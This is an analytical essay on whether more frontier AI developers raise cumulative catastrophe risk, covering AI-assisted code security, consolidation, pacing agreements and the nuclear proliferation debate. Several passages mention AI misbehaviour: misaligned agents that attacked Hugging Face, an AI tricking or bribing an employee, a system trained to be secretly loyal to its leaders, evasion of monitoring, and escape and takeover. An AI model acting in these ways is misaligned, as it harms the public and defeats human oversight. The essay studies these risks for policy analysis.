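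The best evidence about attack and defence comes from software, where an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has twenty serious flaws, and a defender's model has a 90% chance of finding each one so it can be fixed. An attacker with an equally good model that searches independently has an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If both models find exactly the same flaws, the attacker finds none that the defender missed. AI models tend to make similar mistakes, which would therefore help defenders here, provided they search first.

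Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales poorly, because fixing one flaw gives no information about those that remain. He uses AI to find code that attackers can reach but a particular user doesn't need, and then to remove it or restrict access to it. In the example, if attackers could then reach only five of the twenty flaws, their chance of success would fall from 85% to 38%.

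A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. The work began with tests that run a library on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, not just the ones someone tries. A separate program checked the proofs, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

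This matters for followers because, if a proof's assumptions hold, even a superintelligent attacker can't find a crash the proof rules out.

But the proofs cover only 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. They also assume that each program does one thing at a time and runs on a simplified model of Linux and of a kind of chip that few personal computers use. And they don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should behave but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and gain an administrator's powers. A proof that the program never crashes wouldn't rule out a flaw like that. An AI system could also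 avoid the need for a software flaw by tricking or bribing an employee.

Defenders also fix flaws much more slowly than they find them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight. Its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, but outside experts had reviewed only 6,376. Many reports were recent, so more fixes will probably follow.

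In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports a harsher assessment by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records. Anthropic's higher figure may include fixes that those records don't show. Maintainers also have to work out which reports are real. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities.

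Human review is the main bottleneck, so a stronger model won't speed up defence much unless people let it check, write and install fixes with less supervision. Byrnes expects people not to trust AI enough to do that. An aligned system might deserve that trust, but people would first have to know it was aligned.

### A method that everyone can afford

The developers of the first aligned system could also publish how they did it. Suppose twenty developers each make one attempt with a 5% risk, and the published method cuts that risk to 0.5%. If all twenty adopt it, the total risk is 9.5%. If two don't, the total is 18%, and those two add more risk than the other eighteen combined. If half don't, the total is 43%.

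A developer in a close race might skip an alignment method that added even 10% to the cost of a model. If the method also made models more useful, as RLHF did, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it, though their models would all share any hidden flaw it had.

Better alignment could even increase the danger. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. For example, suppose a release would earn a company $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion. The company releases the system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. At a 20% risk, it holds the system back and the public faces no danger. If a new alignment method cuts the risk to 2%, the company releases the system. If ten companies do the same, the total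 risk to the public rises from zero to 18%. This assumes that the companies estimate the risk correctly and that unreleased systems are harmless. If the companies would have released their systems anyway, the method would make everyone much safer.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also warns of a "bad principal problem", in which an AI system is aligned with someone who has harmful aims. A cheap method for making AI obey its owner would work just as well for a dictator or a terrorist. If everyone adopted it, accidents with misaligned AI might become rare, but deliberate misuse could become easier because the systems would be more reliable.

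## Whether merging frontier projects would lower the risk

*Consolidation* means reducing the number of frontier projects by merger, licensing or treaty. It leaves fewer critical attempts, which lowers the cumulative risk if nothing else changes. But a merged project may be more or less dangerous than the companies it replaces, and developers left outside may rush in response.

### How many attempts each proposal leaves

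Suppose five American and two Chinese developers are each about to make one critical attempt, and each attempt has an independent 2% risk. The table shows what would remain under different proposals if the risk per attempt stayed at 2% and no new developers appeared.

| Proposal | Critical attempts left | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 13% |
| One American developer stops and helps another | 6 | 11% |
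| The US government licenses only two developers | 4 | 7.8% |
| One American project | 3 | 5.9% |
| A ban in the United States alone | 2 | 4.0% |
| One international project | 1 | 2.0% |
| A worldwide ban that works | 0 | 0% |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any rival that shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to building AGI first. Such a promise is weak because the company that makes it also decides whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI hasn't stood down for Anthropic, and its leaders now emphasise the benefits of competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

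Under licensing, several companies would keep operating, but a government would decide which could train or release the strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei moved towards this in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Tests reduce the number of attempts only if some developers fail them or can't afford them.

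A national project, sometimes called a Manhattan Project for AI, would combine one country's laboratories, while in an international project several governments would build AGI together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines how desirable an international project would be and what the best version might look like. Such a project would leave the fewest attempts of any proposal that still builds AGI. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, as MIRI believes, the one remaining attempt would probably fail.

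MIRI therefore wants a ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

A fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, a training run at the limit in three years would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. The treaty therefore also restricts research, and its members could change the limits. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban might last decades, give up useful AI and the American lead, and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they see more such routes on the present course. A national law alone,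 such as the Sanders-Casar bill in the US Congress, could stop only the attempts within American reach.

### The break-even point

Five independent projects at 2% each carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. One merged project that makes a single attempt is safer as long as its own risk stays below 9.6%, so it could be almost five times as dangerous as each of the companies and still improve the odds. In general, merging *n* projects with a risk of *p* each helps if:

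**risk of the merged project < 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

The same limit applies to each generation of models if the merged project builds as many generations as each company would have.

Shared flaws lower the break-even point. Suppose half of each company's 2% risk comes from a flaw common to all five. The total risk is then 5.9%, and merging helps only if the merged project's risk is below that. If all of the risk came from a common flaw, the total would be 2%, and merging would help only if the merged project were more careful than the individual companies.

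A merged project would probably take more care. It would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could spend extra months on testing, and its safety researchers could all work on one system instead of five. But if its leaders chose a flawed alignment method, no other American laboratory would be trying a different one, and few outsiders would know enough to notice the mistake.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could slow separate companies down. A merger would also remove rivals' reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

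China's response could matter more. Pooling American chips might give the merged project a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American weights or blockade Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. In the example with seven developers, merging the American projects into one cuts the total risk from 13% to 5.9% if the Chinese developers' risk stays at 2% each. If they hurried and their risk rose to 5.9% each, the total would return to 13%.

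Merging also lowers the risk of theft only if the merged project is less likely to be robbed than at least one of the separate companies would be. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A merged project with a 20% chance would be slightly safer than the five together, despite being four times as likely to be robbed as any one of them. It would probably have government protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. Forethought adds that a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. In the online discussion of the analysis, one participant expected the US government to be able to protect between two and five projects to a high standard. If so, security is a reason to limit the number of projects, but not to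 just one.

Other readers thought the analysis had missed the main benefits of merging. One expected merging to slow progress massively, giving safety researchers more time. Another argued that risk accumulates across projects. The comparison should include this argument, at least for risks the projects don't share.

### The objection from concentrated power

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would be a mistake, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people.

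Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell their best models soon and cheaply, which gives everyone else access to them. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, which would leave the rest of the world much weaker by comparison. A single project and the US government would also become closer and less independent of each other. The president and other officials can work closely with only a few projects, so a single project would get more of their attention and help.

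In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. The project's leaders might train the AI to be loyal to them while appearing to serve the public. Rival developers would have the skill to discover this and a motive to expose it. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what kind of future humanity chose.

Defenders of a merger can reply that governments could design the project to prevent this. It might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought answers that these protections would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Once the project had enormous power, its leaders might ignore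 the rules, and Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would reliably stop them.

Separate companies don't guarantee a balance of power either, because one may get far ahead of the others. If that happens, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. This would limit the leader's power, but it would also help more developers make critical attempts.

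Whether the lower accident risk from merging outweighs the higher risk of a power grab depends on the risk per attempt. Suppose a merged project carries a 3% risk of an accident and an 8% risk that someone uses it to seize power, while five separate companies carry a 2% accident risk each and a 1% risk of a power grab between them. The totals are almost equal, at 10.8% for the merged project and 10.5% for the five companies. Now suppose alignment is much harder, so every project, merged or not, has a 20% accident risk. The total is then 26% for the merged project and 68% for the five companies.

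Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and lists this estimate among the reasons it could be wrong. It might also be wrong about how well regulation can slow separate companies, or about how China would react. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. It thinks having good rules for a project, or a group of projects, matters more than the number of projects.

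### Whether separate firms can restrain themselves

A merger would be less necessary if rivals could slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two firms that care only about their own profits would do this.

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. Safety, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the stronger firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

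If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, its profit is:

**profit = *e*^(*αA* − *βB*)**

Here *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together, but each would like to be ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once they are level at the safety threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. A pattern is stable if neither firm could gain by departing from it while the other keeps to it.

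Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever capability is above safety. Full speed adds 1 − *g* more units of capability a year than pacing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. When *λ* is lower than this extra growth, the firms find the growth worth the danger, and permanent pacing is impossible.

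A leader whose rival will race whatever happens could avoid the danger for a while by slowing down until the rival caught up. The leader would lose (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, since the rival's progress would be the same either way. When *λ* is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is still worthwhile, so racing isn't stable. When *λ* is between the two values, both patterns are stable.

The table assumes that *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1.

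| Speed of safety (*g*) | Firms can't keep pacing if the yearly hazard is below | Racing stops being stable if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less by waiting for it. Greater danger does too, so moderate dangers can be the hardest to avoid. With *g* at 0.5 and a hazard of 4% a year, both firms would race, and the chance of disaster after ten years would be 33%. Most people would think this reckless, but the firms in the model race because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to society.

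In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Each would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing.

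### Why hidden models make pacing harder

That threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of each other's progress only after a delay of *L* years. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responded. It would earn no extra profit until it released its models, but by then the rival couldn't erase the lead.

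In the middle range, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. The table gives the longest delay that keeps pacing stable when the hazard is constant, *g* is 0.5, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 8% | 3.5 years |

Firms cannot pace when the hazard is below 5%, however short the delay. Above 10%, they can pace whatever the delay, because neither firm gains from racing in secret.

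Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside them and report on unreleased models. This may be hard to do. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, the company removed most of the key evidence from the assessment. An evaluator might avoid this problem by publishing a single figure for each company's progress without explaining how the company achieved it.

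The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. The danger depends only on the stronger firm, so the second adds no separate chance of an accident. A merger would therefore lower the risk only if it slowed the leader, which it might not do. If the merged firm's profits grew by the full *α* for each unit of progress, with no rival to reduce them, it would race at any hazard below 10% in the example with *g* at 0.5, whereas two rivals could have paced at any hazard above 5%. A monopoly would still seek profit, though it might be under less pressure to improve its products.

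### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh were responding to AI companies' public change of mind. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now worries that AI is speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

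Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei proposed putting some of this into law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

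The first step would shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the second resembles their pacing agreement. But the firms in the model can see the safety threshold, whereas real companies would first have to agree on how to measure it.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

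OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on overall ability (137 points against 149). A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

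A limit on pre-training perplexity might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Companies could also easily worsen their scores without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. They would welcome a perplexity limit but prefer other ways of slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a measure that companies can cheat has the same effect as a long delay, because a firm can race while appearing to slow down.

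凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of that research AI already does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Faking all of these measures would be harder than faking one score, especially with evaluators inside the companies. But more measures give companies more to disagree about, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept a common method.

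### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so AI companies want an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

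The danger may be real despite these interests, and OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September did hurt its competitive position. But the interests give the public a reason to look closely at the kind of limit the companies propose. If everyone has to improve at the same slow rate, the leader keeps its lead, and smaller companies may never catch up. Amodei presents it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that companies needn't lose their commercial advantage.

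A ceiling on capability, by contrast, lets followers catch up while the leader waits. This would be fairer to competitors and spread power more widely, but it would also bring more developers to the same level. Suppose the ceiling is set slightly too high, so that each developer that reaches it runs an independent 0.5% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 1.5% with three developers and 9.5% with twenty. Regulators would therefore have to set the ceiling low enough for the number of developers they expect to reach it, including careless ones.

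## What the spread of nuclear weapons shows

Political scientists have long argued about whether each new country with nuclear weapons makes a catastrophe more likely. The case that it does resembles the case against adding AI developers. Any country with the weapons might fire them in anger or by accident, so more countries mean more chances of a nuclear war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) says that most people believe this and argues that they are wrong.

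### Waltz and Sagan

Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. Governments have often started wars because they expected to win, or expected to lose little if they were defeated. A government with a nuclear-armed enemy can't count on either, because the enemy could retaliate as long as some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. The government doesn't need to calculate whether it would lose two cities or ten, Waltz argued, since losing two would be reason enough not to fight.

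Waltz accepted that *n* in the formula for cumulative risk would rise, but he expected *p* to fall by more. He preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to no spread, because some countries might otherwise ruin themselves in conventional arms races and wars. But he opposed a rapid spread, because new owners need time to learn to live with the weapons.

His main critic, Scott Sagan, agrees that nuclear war is in nobody's interest but doubts that this is enough to prevent one. The two debate in a later book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where Sagan argues that the people who handle the weapons work in large organisations with their own routines and interests. Someone who reports a safety problem may be blamed for it, so many problems go unreported. Military officers also tend to favour *preventive war*, which means attacking a rival before it grows stronger. Sagan thinks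 strong civilian control can restrain them, but many new nuclear states lack it.

Even strong civilian control may not be enough. *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) describes an Indian military exercise near Pakistan in 1986–87 that involved about 250,000 troops. According to a senior associate of India's army chief, the chief hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. The commander of India's western army later wrote that the prime minister hadn't known about the plan.

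Sagan expects newer nuclear states to have more accidents than the older ones did. The newer states often have less money for safety devices, and they work in secret, so fewer people check what they do. Rivals that share a border have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Their bombs may also be poorly designed. United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi design so unstable that one of them wouldn't have wanted to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.

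### Forecasts and near-accidents

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Waltz counted seven in 1981 and expected ten, twelve or eighteen someday. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, count nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Waltz cites an estimate that over forty countries could have built nuclear weapons by about 1980, but most felt safe enough without them or relied on an ally that had them. Using forty as *n* would have greatly overestimated the number of nuclear states. Some of the restraint was forced, though. Narang and Sagan point out that efforts to stop Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya from getting the weapons led to long wars and crises.

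No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been many alarming incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. Two days later, a technician loaded a training tape into a radar system, and the operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, discovering the mistake only when no explosion followed.

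Sagan found that the military didn't change the relevant procedures after these incidents, and that it repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. Some precautions also created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over a radar base in Greenland, so that if the base stopped communicating, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The bombers on this mission carried nuclear weapons, and in January 1968 one crashed near the base. If one of its weapons had caused a nuclear explosion, the explosion would have looked to commanders like proof of an attack.

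*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. It doesn't estimate how close each one came, because experts disagree. Some think many incidents came quite close, while others think none has since the Second World War. For example, in 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, may have prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo by refusing his consent. According to other accounts, he only helped calm the captain, who was never close to launching it.

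The number of incidents sets a rough upper limit on how dangerous they were on average. If each of 60 incidents had independently carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. So the average risk per incident was probably below 5%, but we can't tell from the record whether it was 1% or almost nothing.

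### Whether nuclear-armed rivals fight less

Researchers have also tested Waltz's theory by comparing pairs of countries. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war is less likely when both countries have nuclear weapons but more likely when only one does. It estimated that two nuclear-armed countries are about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than two countries without the weapons.

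That number is a product of the method. If no nuclear pair in the data has fought a war, a standard statistical model can keep improving its fit by increasing the estimated effect without limit. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used more suitable methods and found that nuclear pairs weren't significantly less likely to fight wars.

Bell and Miller's result depends heavily on one conflict. In 1999 Indian forces fought Pakistani soldiers who had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than 1,000 soldiers died, close to the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* gives their estimates with and without the Kargil conflict.

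| How researchers treat Kargil | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 1.6 times | 0.09 to 30 times |
| A war | 0.47 times | 0.08 to 3 times |

Counting one more war reverses the direction of the best estimate, and both intervals are so wide that nuclear weapons could make war either much more or much less likely.

More data about other countries wouldn't necessarily help. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 nuclear pairs and 13,813 pairs in which neither country has nuclear weapons. Most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little reason to fight anyway, so they show little about how India and Pakistan would behave without nuclear weapons.

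Nuclear weapons may also change how countries fight. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh), however, found that nuclear-armed countries start no more military disputes than other countries and are involved in fewer. Neither result shows how likely a nuclear war is.

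### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

About eighty years have passed since the last use of nuclear weapons in war. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the formula for cumulative risk applies, with years in place of attempts.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Risk over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 45% | 18% |
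| 2% | 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 64% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it fits a risk of 1% quite well. Steward likewise concludes that history is consistent with one nuclear war every hundred years. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% equally likely would now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Their average estimate would have fallen just slightly, from 0.55% to 0.39%.

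Counting crises instead of years leaves even more uncertainty. Steward thinks nuclear war was a credible danger in only three crises: Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. Even if each had carried a 50% risk, the world would have had a one in eight chance of getting through all three without nuclear war.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is true of the claim that deterrence never fails. But Waltz could still be right that more nuclear states lower the total risk, even if a war happened. One war would show that the risk wasn't zero, but not whether the spread of the weapons had raised or lowered it.

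The future may also differ from the past. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The Restraining Effect of Nuclear Deterrence*, sees the war in Ukraine as evidence that nuclear weapons still restrain their owners. Narang and Sagan are more worried, partly because in 2019 India became the first nuclear state to bomb the undisputed territory of another. They think luck has played a large part in keeping recent crises from escalating. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it is too much to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years.

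The record also doesn't show how much danger each new country adds. Doubling the number of nuclear countries from nine to eighteen would more than quadruple the number of pairs, from 36 to 153, but the risk wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion, because some pairs are less dangerous than others. Britain and France are allies, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data had no military conflict. The danger a new nuclear state adds probably depends more on its enemies and on how it controls its weapons than on how many other countries have them.

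### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the war, leaders on both sides heard fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. As far as some of the physicists knew, the first test was a critical attempt by the definition used for AI. Polborn quotes the memoirs of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, remembered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't assure him the reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star.

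The American physicists disagreed about the danger. Hans Bethe was convinced there was none. Compton reportedly said he would stop the project if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. These recollections were published years later, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Polborn also objects that nobody could have known the risk so precisely, because the main danger was that the physicists were using the wrong theory. A later hydrogen bomb test produced an explosion two and a half times as powerful as expected because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as almost inert.

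Germany never came close to building a bomb, but its project illustrates how a second developer can raise the total risk even when both face the same danger. Suppose there was a 1% chance that all atomic bombs would ignite the air, and a 99% chance that none would. If both projects tested a bomb, the total risk would still be 1%. But if each project had an independent 50% chance of refusing to go ahead, the risk would be 0.5% with one project and 0.75% with two, because both would have to refuse to prevent a test.

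The first nuclear test, in 1945, showed everyone that a bomb of that size wouldn't ignite the air, because that risk depended on physics rather than on who built the bomb. One developer's success with AI is much less reassuring, because the next system may be trained differently or be much stronger.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Waltz's argument depends on a slow spread, and nuclear weapons did spread slowly. Making them takes enriched uranium or plutonium, so a country that steals a design still has to produce the material. But anyone with suitable computers can run a published AI model, and the best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the closed ones. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they limit who can train a leading model more than who can run a finished one. Most of the forty countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.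 AI companies have much stronger reasons to go ahead, because AI earns money and a nuclear arsenal only costs money.

Deterrence works on a government because the government controls its weapons and has cities to lose. A misaligned AI might have no territory to defend, and if it no longer obeyed its developer, threatening the developer wouldn't restrain it. A terrorist using a downloaded model might be impossible to identify or willing to die. Waltz's reasoning fits better when two governments have AI systems that obey them. But he also relied on neither side being able to destroy enough of the other's missiles to prevent retaliation, and a government with a large enough lead in AI might hope to do that.

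A proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would use deterrence before a powerful AI is finished. A government would hold back from seeking AI dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. This could work even if nobody could control the finished AI, since the threat is aimed at the people deciding whether to build it. But rivals would have to discover the project in time and agree on what counted as too dangerous.

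Nuclear programmes are often detectable because they need large, distinctive facilities. Sagan describes how American analysts found secret Soviet missile silos by looking for triple fences and roads with unusually wide curves. Large data centres are also hard to hide, which is why treaty proposals for AI concentrate on chips. But satellites can't show what a computer is calculating, and a stolen model fits on portable storage devices.

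The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much damage a single failure can do. An accidental nuclear explosion would probably be a local disaster, and would lead to nuclear war only if a country mistakenly retaliated. People would therefore have a chance to stop after the first explosion. They might not have that chance if one escaped AI system could take over by itself. The nuclear comparison would be closer if a takeover required several systems to escape at about the same time.

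Overall, Sagan's argument applies to AI better than Waltz's does. In AI companies too, warnings can fail to reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But Sagan's argument doesn't show that the total risk is high, since there have been many nuclear near-accidents but no nuclear war since 1945. Waltz complained that his opponents listed dangers they could imagine without showing how likely those dangers were, which is also a fair criticism of people who multiply guesses about *p*.

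Writers on AI draw on both sides of this debate. The hope that rival AI systems will keep one another in check resembles Waltz's view of nuclear rivals, although it assumes that people can control at least some of the systems. Polborn uses the wartime bomb projects to argue that competition can make developers reckless even when they fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. Supporters of an AI treaty want to prevent the kind of spread that Waltz was willing to accept, and they can point out that even he argued only for a slow spread.
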